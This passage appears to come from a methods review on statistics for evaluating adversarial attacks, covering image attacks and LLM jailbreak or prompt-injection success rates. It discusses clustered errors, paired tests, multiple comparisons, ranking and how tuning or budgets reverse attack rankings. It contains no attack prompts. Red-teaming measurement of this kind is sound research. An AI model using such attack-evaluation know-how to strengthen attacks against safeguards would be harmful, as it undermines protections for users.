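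Always taking the most probable next token removes the randomness of the responses, but Miller advises against it as a way to reduce noise. If the questions in his example of evenly spread chances are true-or-false, a model that always gives its most probable answer will be right every time on questions where its chance was above one half and wrong every time on the others. The within-case variance falls from 1/6 to zero, but the between-case variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single answer per question is still 1/4, and repeats can no longer reduce it. The average score can also change. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it rises from 67% to 75% for the same model.

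A common mistake is to treat 50 requests run twice as 100 independent cases, which gives a standard error of 5.0 points instead of the correct 6.3. The mistake grows with more repeats. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests how language models play strategic games, has many trials that share a prompt. Intervals that accounted for this grouping were, at the median, 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated every trial as independent. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) uses a single scenario, with 30 runs per condition. Where a model showed a behaviour in all 30 runs, the Wilson interval is 88.6% to 100%, but such intervals do not support conclusions about other scenarios, as the appendix warns.

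### Why near-duplicates add less

Two rewordings of a request behave much like two runs on the same request. Suppose the $n$ cases fall into groups of $k$, and let $r$ be the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same group. It is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Each case still contributes $p(1-p)$ to the variance of the number of successes, but it now contributes a further $r\,p(1-p)$ for each of its $k-1$ partners. The variance of the success rate becomes

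$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)r\bigr]$$

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent cases would give, namely

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If 100 prompts come in pairs with a correlation of 0.5, they count as $100/1.5$, or about 67, independent prompts. The standard error at a 50% success rate is then 6.1 points instead of 5.0. With the variances used above, two runs on the same request have a correlation of $0.15/0.25=0.6$. By the same formula, 50 requests run twice count as $100/1.6=62.5$ independent cases, which again gives a standard error of 6.3 points.

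Adding more rewordings soon stops helping. If results for versions of the same request have a correlation of 0.5, ten original requests in two versions each give about as much information as 13 independent cases. Using ten versions of each raises that to about 18, and adding more can't raise it above 20.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on real results, though from mathematics and programming benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic consists of templates for school mathematics problems, each with many versions. Qiu repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much a small language model's score varied between draws. With one problem from each of 100 templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Versions of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so by the formula above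 100 problems from ten templates count as only 13. Intervals that treated the 100 problems as independent contained the target score in just 51% of draws. (The gap between 9.2 and 2.7 is even larger than the formula predicts, because the sets of 100 templates used up much of the available pool and so varied less than independent samples would.)

Even a weak correlation can substantially reduce the effective sample size when the groups are large. The 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software projects, and Qiu found a typical correlation of only about 0.04 between tasks from the same project. But 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random, because each task shared its project with 19 others. The correlation ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across the middle 90% of the systems tested. For jailbreaks, it presumably varies with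 the attack and the target model, so a dataset's effective size would differ between comparisons.

If the groups are known, Miller recommends clustered standard errors. To compute one, subtract the average score from each case's score and add up the results within each group. If $D_c$ is the total for group $c$, then

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

When cases in the same group tend to succeed or fail together, their deviations from the average add up instead of cancelling, which increases the standard error. MGSM is a benchmark of 250 mathematics questions, each asked in several languages. An Anthropic model's clustered standard error on it, which accounts for this grouping, was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 without the correction. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

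This correction needs many groups, because it uses the groups in the test set to estimate how much groups differ. Qiu tried a related method, which resamples whole groups, and found that its 95% intervals contained the target 85% of the time with ten templates and never when all 40 programming tasks came from one project. Estimating $r$ from other results, such as earlier systems' scores on the same benchmark, and widening the ordinary interval by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}$ worked better. For the success rate of a single try, this brought coverage to between 93% and 98%. But coverage reached only 76% with ten templates when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 tries was correct. Many jailbreak success rates also count a request as a success if any of $K$ tries works, so the correction may well be too small for them too. Removing near-duplicates before running the attacks avoids the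 problem, provided enough requests remain.

### Is the normal approximation good enough for small evaluations?

Miller recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem throughout, with intervals that extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. He notes that the theorem holds for any scores with finite variance if there are many questions. He doesn't specify how many, and one of his illustrative tables applies the method to a benchmark with 164 questions.

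Bowyer and colleagues agree that evaluations need error bars and accept the normal method for benchmarks with thousands of questions. They object to using it on newer, more specialised benchmarks, which often have only tens or hundreds because good questions are expensive. They tested the method on simulated evaluations with known success rates, drawing 100 rates evenly from 0 to 1 and generating 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it in 7.5% of cases instead of the intended 5%. The method did worse on smaller datasets. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also failed. With 50 successes in 50, for example, every resample consists of 50 successes, so the interval has no width.

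Wilson's interval stayed close to its target, and so did a simple Bayesian one. The Bayesian method starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ cases, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+n-s$, and the interval is the middle 95% of it. For 50 in 50 it runs from 93.0% to just under 100%. (Beyer and colleagues attribute their interval for 75 in 150 to the same starting assumption, but their formula is Clopper–Pearson's. The Bayesian interval would be slightly narrower, about 42.1% to 57.9%.)

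The two papers disagree less than the second one's title suggests. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal method is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold, and they say there is no fixed number of cases below which it always fails. They argue that it is safer to use a method that works for both small and large numbers of cases, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a given number is large enough.

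The argument for Wilson's interval is convincing for a single success rate. Standard software computes it in one line, and it does no worse than the normal interval on large test sets. For 95 successes in 100, the normal interval is 90.7% to 99.3% and Wilson's is 88.8% to 97.8%, so both ends are between one and two points lower. Strong attacks on weakly defended models score in this range, so the normal interval makes them look a little better than the data justify.

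The argument is weaker for grouped data and for comparisons between models. In the simulations with grouped questions, intervals based on clustered standard errors fell short of their 95% target on small datasets, and only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups reached it. But Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model and starting assumptions that this method uses, an advantage it would not have on real requests. They also tried data that did not fit the assumptions, and report that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than those based on the normal approximation. That is somewhat reassuring, but it is a lower standard than reaching 95%. Qiu's results on real benchmarks support their doubts about methods that rely on a few groups, but Qiu did not test the Bayesian alternative.

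For success rates near the middle of the scale, the number of cases affects the interval's width much more than the choice of formula does. With 30 successes in 50 cases, the normal interval is 27 percentage points wide and Wilson's is 26. With 60 successes in 100, both are about 19 points wide.

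## How should a difference between two attacks be tested?

Many readers compare two attacks by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. But the difference can also be significant when the intervals overlap, as *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on household health surveys, warns.

Suppose attack A succeeds on 65 of 100 requests and attack B on 50 of a different 100. Wilson's intervals are 55% to 74% and 40% to 60%, so they overlap. Yet an unpaired test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03, which is significant. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two true rates were equal.)

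Two rates can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If both rates have a standard error of $s$, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds $2\times1.96s$, or $3.92s$. By the formula in the previous section, the difference has a standard error of $\sqrt2\,s$, so the gap is already significant from $1.96\sqrt2\,s$, or $2.77s$. In simulations from *Contrasting Diversity Values*, an ecology paper, checking whether 84% intervals overlap came closest to a test at the 5% level. That rule works only for independent samples, but attacks are normally run on the same requests.

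### Running both attacks on the same cases

Some requests are easy for almost any attack and others are hard for all of them. If a test set happens to contain many easy requests, both success rates go up, but the difference between them changes much less. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the standard error of the difference as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

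where $r$ is the correlation between the two attacks' outcomes across cases. If $r=0$ this is the unpaired formula. If $r=0.5$ and the two standard errors are equal, the variance halves. (In the example behind his figure of 969 questions, Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 but puts the saving at a third. His own formula gives a half, which lowers the requirement to about 730.)

To use the pairing, a researcher needs the outcome of both attacks on each case, which falls into one of four cells. In this invented example A succeeds on 60% of cases and B on 50%, and the larger test set has exactly the same proportions as the smaller one:

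| Outcome on a case | 50 cases | 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 23 | 46 |
| Only A succeeds | 7 | 14 |
| Only B succeeds | 2 | 4 |
| Neither succeeds | 18 | 36 |

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the middle two rows, since cases on which the attacks agree can't favour either. If the true success rates are equal, a case on which they disagree is as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a fair coin. Write $b$ for the cases that only A wins and $c$ for those that only B wins. The exact p-value is twice the probability that $b+c$ tosses give the rarer side $\min(b,c)$ times or fewer:

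$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}$$

(If $b=c$, the p-value is 1.)

With 50 cases, the two attacks disagree on nine, split 7 to 2. The probability of two or fewer heads in nine tosses of a fair coin is $(1+9+36)/512$, or 0.09, so the two-sided $p$ is about 0.18. With 100 cases, the split is 14 to 4 and $p$ is about 0.03. An unpaired test on the same 100 cases gives about 0.16, because it treats the two attacks' results as independent even though they share 46 successes and 36 failures.

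The gain from pairing depends on how much the attacks agree. If their successes had been unrelated, only A would have succeeded on about 30 cases and only B on about 20, and the exact test would have given a p-value of 0.20, no better than the unpaired test. At the disagreement rates in the table, the paired test needs roughly 140 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point lead, while an unpaired test needs 385 per attack.

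Readers can't run the paired test from published success rates alone. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 cases and attack B on 50. If they disagree on only ten cases, and A succeeds on all ten, the p-value is 0.002. If they disagree on 90, with A succeeding on 50 and B on 40, it is about 0.34. Readers can run the test if a paper releases each attack's outcome on every case.

On real data, a paired test can give a much smaller p-value than an unpaired one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compares attack success between two variants of the same encoded prompts, with 100 prompts for each combination of model and attack. In one comparison the success rate fell from 52% to 28%, and the exact paired test gave a p-value of $3\times10^{-6}$. That p-value implies that 26 prompts succeeded only under the first variant and 2 only under the second. An unpaired test on the same rates would give about $5\times10^{-4}$.

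### Is the exact test too cautious?

The exact test cannot give a significant result at the 5% level with fewer than six disagreements, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.0625. It is also conservative in larger samples. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated error rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The exact test gave a false positive 2.0% of the time on average, when a test at the 5% level allows up to 5%, so it wastes power.

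They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in the scenarios and averaged 3.5%. In the invented example, it gives a p-value of 0.11 for 50 cases and 0.02 for 100. One of their medical examples has 22 disagreements, split 16 to 6. The exact p-value is 0.053 and the mid-p value is 0.035, so the difference is significant at the 5% level only with the mid-p version.

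Software tends to follow older advice. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and an approximation with a "continuity correction" otherwise. Fagerland and colleagues advise against both, since the correction makes the approximation about as cautious as the exact test. The mid-p version seems the better default for small attack comparisons, but a researcher should choose it before seeing the results, because computing both versions and reporting the smaller p-value weakens the protection against false positives that either offers.

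### How large is the difference?

A p-value doesn't give the size of A's lead. An approximate 95% interval for the paired difference is

$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For 100 cases this gives 10 points plus or minus 8.1, so A's lead is between about 2 and 18 points. The unpaired interval runs from −4 to 24. For 50 cases, even the paired interval runs from −1 to 21. The formula has the same flaw as the one for the normal interval for a single rate, since it gives an interval of zero width if the attacks never disagree.

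The paired bootstrap is an alternative that needs no formula for the standard error. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure for language-model benchmarks. The program draws $n$ cases at random with replacement, records the difference between the two methods' results on those cases, and repeats this 1,000 times. Both methods must be compared on the same drawn cases, because separate draws would lose the pairing. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the interval. *ASPI* (2026), a study of attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, reports both this interval and McNemar's exact test for its success rates.

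### Losses and perturbation sizes

McNemar's test works only for outcomes that are either success or failure. For a numerical outcome, such as a loss or the smallest change that fools an image classifier, the researcher can subtract one attack's result from the other's on each case and test whether the differences centre on zero.

On the five images from the first section, attack A needed changes of 2, 3, 4, 10 and 12 levels, and B needed 5, 6, 7, 7 and 8. If both lists give the images in the same order, the differences (B minus A) are 3, 3, 3, −3 and −4. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks these differences by size, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. The four differences of size 3 share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets 2.5, and the difference of size 4 gets rank 5. The ranks add up to 7.5 for the three images where A needed the smaller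 change and also to 7.5 for the two where B did, so the test gives no evidence that either attack is better.

A permutation test uses the differences themselves. If the attacks are interchangeable, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Five images have $2^5=32$ possible patterns of signs, and the p-value is the share of patterns whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total of 2. All 32 patterns meet this condition, so $p=1$. Even if A had won on every image, two of the 32 patterns would have been as extreme, giving $p=0.0625$, so five images can't produce a significant result with this test. *evalci* checks every pattern for up to 12 cases and a random sample of patterns for more. The permutation test is the same as McNemar's exact test when applied to successes and failures, because flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing.

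The signed-rank test handles failed attacks better than a test based on the mean. If an attack never fools the classifier on some image, the change it needs is infinite. That makes the average infinite too, but in the signed-rank test the image only gets the highest rank. The test doesn't measure the difference in pixel levels, so the paper should also report something like the median difference with a paired bootstrap interval.

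Some papers use a test for independent samples instead. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) applies the Mann–Whitney test to the success rates of attacks on one model under different prompt configurations. If both sets of results come from the same requests, this test can't make use of the pairing.

### Several runs or several models per request

Suppose a researcher runs the 50 requests in the table on two versions of a model so similar that each outcome is the same on both. The researcher now has 100 pairs of outcomes, and those where the attacks differ split 14 to 4. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.03 instead of 0.18, so the result becomes significant even though the second version added no information.

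As with a single success rate, repeated runs of the same request are not independent. The simplest remedy is to average each attack's results over all runs of a request, take the difference between the two averages, and treat each request as one observation. A permutation test then flips the sign of a request's whole difference, and a bootstrap draws whole requests with all their runs. The clustered standard error from the previous section also accounts for repeated runs if it is applied to the differences and grouped by request. In the example it is 5.8 points, the same as for 50 requests, whereas the ordinary formula gives 4.1.

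*Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) shows the method on real data. It compares prompts for detecting morphed face photographs, using three attack pairs from each of 40 people, and its bootstrap resamples the people. One prompt beat another on 15 attack pairs and lost on none. McNemar's test on those pairs gives $p=0.00006$. The 15 wins came from 13 people, and counting each person once gives $p=0.0002$. The correction changes little because most of the wins came from different people.

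A mixed-effects model can handle requests, groups of requests and several attacks in one analysis, but it's easy to specify wrongly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. The first analysis accounted for the subject of a question but not for the question itself, so it lost the pairing between answers to the same question, and the software gave no warning. The standard error of a difference was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired analysis gives. Adding a term for each question reduced it to 1.30.

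### Many comparisons

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive up to one time in 20, so a paper with many tests will probably contain some false positives. Luo and Han's 19 attacks form 171 pairs. If all 19 were equally strong, testing every pair at the 5% level could be expected to produce eight or nine false positives.

In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, four equally good models answered the same 400 questions. At least one of the six pairwise comparisons was significant in 19% of experiments. The rate would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but comparisons that share a model tend to produce false positives together.

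The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which brought the simulated figure down to 4%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee with more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose a new attack has p-values of 0.004, 0.012 and 0.031 against three older ones. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.0167 for all three, so the last difference is not significant. Holm's thresholds are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three differences are significant.

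How much a paper needs to correct for multiple tests depends on what it claims. A claim that the new attack beats all the older attacks it was compared with needs no correction if each test is significant at the 5% level. If the claim is false, at least one older attack is at least as good as the new one, and the test against that attack has at most a 5% chance of a false positive. A paper that runs 20 tests and reports only the significant ones does need a correction.

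On Mandujano Reyes's real data, five of the 15 pairs were significant before correction and three afterwards. One of those three had a p-value of 0.0034 in the mixed model, where the threshold was 0.0033, so whether it was significant depended on which of two reasonable analyses he used. Fewer differences remain significant after correction when the test set is small. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), a study of legal reasoning by language models, compared six models on the same 30 cases with exact McNemar tests. The paper relies mainly on two of the significant differences, and only one remained significant after Bonferroni correction.

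### A test of 1,690 hypotheses

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) made the most ambitious use of such tests on attacks in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*. They split existing attacks into components, such as the loss, the optimiser and whether the attack starts from a random point, and recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of which were new. They ran these on seven datasets, three of images and four of security data such as network traffic, for 1,000 steps in each of ten trials.

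They scored each attack by the area between its accuracy curve and the best result at each budget, as Cinà and colleagues later did. A smaller area means a better attack. Their budget combined the size of the change with computing time, weighted in different ways.

Each hypothesis had the form "component X is better than component Y under condition Z". For example, one loss might beat another on the phishing-website dataset. The paper tested all 1,690 hypotheses with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, using median areas over the ten trials. If no component had made any difference, about 17 hypotheses would have passed a threshold of 0.01 by chance. The paper therefore divided 0.01 by 1,690, which gives about 6 in a million (it rounds this down to 5).

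Of the 1,690 hypotheses, 1,536 passed. All 86 significant results about a change of variables that keeps pixel values within their valid range favoured leaving it out. Random starts helped in 51 of 83 significant comparisons. Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each input feature, won half of its 503 comparisons with other optimisers.

The p-values are less trustworthy than these counts. For 344 hypotheses they were below about $10^{-308}$, too small for a computer's usual number format. A signed-rank test needs at least 1,000 pairs to produce such a value, and these pairs came from 576 attacks built from the same few components and run on seven datasets, so many of them were closely related. Bonferroni's correction accounts for the number of tests but not for dependence between the pairs within each test.

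Sheatsley and colleagues also report a more informative measure, the effect size, which is the percentage of pairs in which the first component had the smaller area. One optimiser beat another in 99% of pairs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while one loss beat another in only 61%, and both results passed the threshold. Among models trained to resist attacks, one comparison had a p-value below 0.00001 although the supposedly better optimiser won only 46% of pairs. This can happen because the signed-rank test also depends on the size of each win.

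### Confidence intervals for ranks

Papers with many attacks often present a ranking, and a rank has uncertainty too. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, explain how to derive an interval for it from pairwise differences. For attack $j$, compute the difference in score from every other attack, with an interval of $c$ standard errors either way. Count the attacks that are significantly better than $j$ and call the number $N^-$. Call the number that are significantly worse $N^+$. With $K$ attacks in total, the interval for the rank of $j$ is

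$$N^-+1 \quad\text{to}\quad K-N^+$$

If an attack is significantly better than seven of nine rivals and significantly worse than none, its rank lies between 1 and 3.

The multiplier $c$ has to be larger than 1.96 because the intervals for all the differences must be correct at the same time. A program computes $c$ by simulating the largest error among the differences many times and taking the value that 95% of these errors stay below. For ten equally precise and independent attacks, $c$ is about 2.7 if the researcher chose attack $j$ in advance.

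Usually the researcher chose the attack because it ranked first, and the top-ranked attack has probably had some luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Simultaneous intervals account for this by covering the ranks of all the attacks together, so they hold for whichever attack the researcher picks. In the same example, this raises $c$ to about 3.2.

Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, used this approach to compare ten attack methods on 60 requests. They clustered the standard errors by request because several variants of a method ran on the same requests. They computed rank intervals separately for each target model, using simultaneous intervals for the method that came first. Its interval contained only rank 1 on two models, but extended to rank 2 and rank 3 on two others. A table of average scores would not have shown that another method might be as good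 as the top one on some models.

Rank intervals are wide when attacks have similar scores, and with 50 requests many would cover most of the list. They also don't show the size of the differences, so an attack can rank first with near certainty and lead by only half a point.

### Does the difference matter?

Suppose image attacks A and B are run on the same 10,000 images, and A alone succeeds on 300 while B alone succeeds on 200. McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.00001, but A's lead is only one percentage point, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.4. Few people would switch attacks for that. Before the experiment, a researcher can decide the smallest lead worth having, then compare the interval with that minimum. If the minimum is five points, A's lead is too small to matter. The 14–4 result on 100 requests is inconclusive, because its interval runs from 2 to 18 points.

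The paired table also shows whether the weaker attack is worth keeping. On those 100 requests, A alone succeeds on 60% and the two attacks together succeed on 64%. Someone testing a defence would want to run both, even though A is significantly better.

The 7–2 result on 50 cases was not significant, but its interval includes a 20-point lead for A. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* describes reading an interval that includes zero as proof of no effect as an error. To support a claim that two attacks are within five points of each other, the whole interval has to lie between −5 and 5 points. At the disagreement rate in the example, that takes at least 280 cases, even if the observed difference is exactly zero.

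A comparison can't distinguish two attacks when nearly every attempt fails or nearly every attempt succeeds. In one cell of *0%, 45%, or 99%*, both variants succeeded on none of 100 prompts. Each variant's true success rate could be as high as about 4%, so one might still be several times as effective as the other. Finding out would require harder or easier requests, or a different target model.

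Comparing p-values is also a mistake. If A beats an older attack C with $p=0.03$ and B beats C with $p=0.18$, that is not evidence that A beats B. Such evidence requires a direct test of A against B.

### Which requests and which models?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. If only the 100 requests in the example matter, and neither the attacks nor the model involve any randomness, then A is better by 60 to 50 and no test is needed. McNemar's p-value of 0.03 is relevant when generalizing to other requests that the researcher might have drawn. Since people write and select the requests in these datasets, the population is at best the requests those people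 would have chosen, which may differ from what real attackers ask for.

The same reasoning applies to target models. Testing 100,000 requests on one model gives very precise evidence about that model but very little about others. To generalise across models, a researcher has to treat each model as one case. If A beats B on five of six models, a coin-toss calculation like the one in McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.22. A would have to win on all six to reach 0.03. These p-values also assume that the models are unrelated, but many models share an architecture, training data or a developer.

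Rankings can change drastically from one target to another. Sheatsley and colleagues ranked their 576 attacks on an ordinary MNIST classifier and on one trained to resist attacks. Under one of their distance measures, with computing time ignored, the ten best attacks on the ordinary classifier had a median rank of 445 on the resistant one.

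## When does tuning or an equal budget reverse a ranking?

In Sheatsley and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of attacks changed with the target model. It can also change on a single target, with the same algorithms and test cases, if a researcher changes one attack's step size or gives both attacks a larger budget.

### How a default setting weakens an attack

Researchers choose an attack's default settings using the models, datasets and budgets they have at the time. Others then run the attack with those settings on other models, often for a different number of steps. The best step size depends on the number of steps, so the default step size may be a poor choice for the new run.

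The better step size can depend on how many steps the attack runs. Suppose the loss is highest when a single pixel is 6.3 levels brighter than at the start, and each step of projected gradient descent moves the pixel by the full step size in the direction that raises the loss. With a step size of 2, the pixel reaches 6 in three steps and then alternates between 8 and 6. With a step size of 0.1, it reaches 6.3 after 63 steps and stays there. After ten steps, the larger step size is better, because it leaves the pixel 1.7 levels from its best value, compared with 5.3 for the smaller one. After 100 steps, the smaller step size is better, because it has no error and the larger one is still 1.7 levels off.

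Many attacks therefore start with large steps and shrink them. A common schedule, cosine annealing, sets the size of step $k$ out of $N$ to

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\alpha_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi k}{N}\right)$$

The step size falls from $\alpha_0$ to zero only if the attack runs for all $N$ steps. If a researcher plans 1,000 steps but a compute cap stops the attack after 100, the step size is still 98% of its initial value. The attack never takes the small steps that would have refined its result, so it stops short of convergence, the point at which more steps no longer help.

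Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence whose apparent strength came mostly from such settings. It combined several networks, with a training objective that rewarded them for differing from one another. The original evaluation used ten steps of projected gradient descent, each a tenth of the limit on the change. Ten such steps add up to exactly the limit, so a pixel that starts at one edge of the permitted range can't reach the other. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a problem because the defence did better than a leading model of the time (30.4% accuracy against 27.8%), and because starting from a random point tended to make the attack weaker, when it normally helps. They then adjusted the attack step by step:

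| Settings | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original: ten steps | 48% | 52% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% | 74% |
| 50 steps | 20% | 80% |
| 250 steps | 10% | 90% |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7% | 93% |

Using more than 250 steps made no difference. A rival attack that succeeded on 70% of the images would have beaten projected gradient descent by 18 points at the original settings and lost by 23 points at the final settings.

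Of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, this is the only one for which they list the choice of optimiser and its settings as the sole theme. Most of the others required a different loss or an attack on a particular component, which changing the step size would not have provided.

### Where two curves cross

The number of steps or tries is a setting too, so a single success rate is one point on a curve of success against budget. Suppose attack A can work on only 60% of requests but has a 10% chance on each try at those. Attack B can work on 90% of requests but has only a 1% chance per try. After $K$ independent tries, their expected success rates are

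$$A(K)=0.6\,(1-0.9^K) \qquad\text{and}\qquad B(K)=0.9\,(1-0.99^K)$$

| Tries per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 39% | 9% |
| 50 | 60% | 36% |
| 100 | 60% | 57% |
| 200 | 60% | 78% |
| 500 | 60% | 89% |

The curves cross at 110 tries. One paper could correctly report that A wins by 24 points at 50 tries, and another that B wins by 18 points at 200. A reader who saw only one of these papers would draw the wrong conclusion about budgets on the other side of the crossing.

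Default budgets can make a comparison more misleading. If A's code makes 10 tries and B's makes 500, B leads by 50 points at the defaults. A is still the better choice for someone limited to 10 tries, because it succeeds more than four times as often as B at that budget.

Giving both attacks the same budget removes that unfairness, but the researcher still has to choose the budget at which to compare them and the unit to measure it in. If one try of B takes three times as much computation as one try of A, B catches up only after using as much computation as 330 of A's tries. The ranking is independent of these choices only if one attack leads at every budget of interest, in every unit.

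A single run can sometimes give the success rate for every number of steps up to its length. Beyer and colleagues judged GCG's prompt after every step and counted a request as a success from the first step that worked. GCG has no step size to shrink, so the first 100 steps of a 500-step run are the same as a 100-step run. This shortcut fails with cosine annealing, because a run planned for 100 steps takes smaller steps near its end than a longer run does at the same point.

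A researcher could also use the curve to judge whether GCG's default of 500 steps is worthwhile, which a success rate measured only at step 500 can't show. By the FLOP counts given earlier, stopping at 250 steps saves enough computation to sample about 22,000 more responses per request. If most successes come early, sampling those responses is a much better use of the computation than running the last 250 steps.

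### Can a program choose the settings?

Researchers working on image attacks have tried to avoid choosing settings by hand. The best-known result is AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020), which *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) describes as a set of four "parameter-free" attacks. Two are versions of APGD with different losses, and APGD adjusts its step size as it runs. The third uses gradients in another way, and the fourth needs no gradients. For each image, AutoAttack keeps the first success from any of the four.

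Yao and colleagues' Adaptive Auto-Attack (2021) treats attacks as sets of interchangeable parts and searches through the combinations. Mura and colleagues object that it wastes computation on weak candidates and doesn't tune the hyperparameters of the attacks it assembles.

Tramèr and colleagues are more sceptical and conclude from their thirteen cases that nobody can automate attacks on new defences. The two positions are partly compatible. A program can test whether an attack needs 250 steps instead of ten, but it is much less likely to produce a suitable loss for a defence whose design nobody anticipated.

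Mura and colleagues automated the tuning of one attack, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. At every step, FMN moves the image along the gradient and adjusts its limit on the size of the change. The limit shrinks by up to 5% if the current image fools the classifier and grows by up to 5% if it doesn't. The original version fixes the loss, optimiser and schedule. Mura and colleagues allowed three losses, three optimisers and two schedules. Two of the optimisers adapt their own step size and need no schedule, which leaves 12 combinations.

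For each combination and each target model, a search program tried 32 sets of hyperparameter values. It spread the first eight over the whole range. To choose the other 24, it used a statistical model that took the settings and predicted the median size of change, and it tried values where the model predicted a good result or where its prediction was uncertain. The tuning used 4,096 images from CIFAR-10 or 1,000 from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The final comparison used a separate 1,000 images from each.

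Tuning can reverse the ranking of FMN and APGD. On 12 robust models (nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet), FMN at its default settings did worse than the better of two APGD versions every time, leaving robust accuracy 1.1 to 3.3 points higher. The best tuned version of FMN beat the better APGD version on 10 of the 12.

Tuning reversed the ranking, but only narrowly. Eight of FMN's ten leads were smaller than one percentage point, or fewer than ten images in 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the count of ten wins also depends on picking the best of three tuned versions after seeing the test results. If only the version that ranked first in tuning counts, FMN wins on seven models, ties on one and loses on four. The results suggest that tuning brought FMN from clearly behind APGD to about level with it.

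The version that came first in tuning lowered robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 points more than its defaults did on every model. Some of this gain may come from a change to the algorithm, since the new version uses a different rule for scaling the gradient. APGD had no comparable search, and Mura and colleagues switched off one of its initialisation steps so that all attacks would start from the same image.

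One combination of loss, optimiser and schedule reached the top three on all nine CIFAR-10 models, but the best initial step size found by tuning varied nearly tenfold, from 0.031 to 0.30. Other settings, such as momentum, also varied, so the step sizes are not strictly comparable. Still, no single default would have suited all nine models unless the attack is quite insensitive to its step size.

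### Equal budgets for 102 implementations

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues instead kept the default settings and equalised the budget. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, from six software libraries and the original authors' code, against five CIFAR-10 models (all 10,000 test images) and four ImageNet models (5,000 images). They report 815 experiments, but the runs they list add up to 650. Their program stops each attack at 2,000 passes and keeps the best altered image found so far, whereas many implementations return only the last image, which may be worse.

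The optimality score, which the first section introduced in words, has this formula for one attack on one model:

$$\text{optimality}=\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\text{area}_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0-\text{area}_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. "Best" means the smallest change that any attack found for each image, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the size limit at which those changes fool the classifier on every image. Each area is measured under the curve of robust accuracy against the size limit, from zero to $\varepsilon_0$. Cinà and colleagues average the score over the target models.

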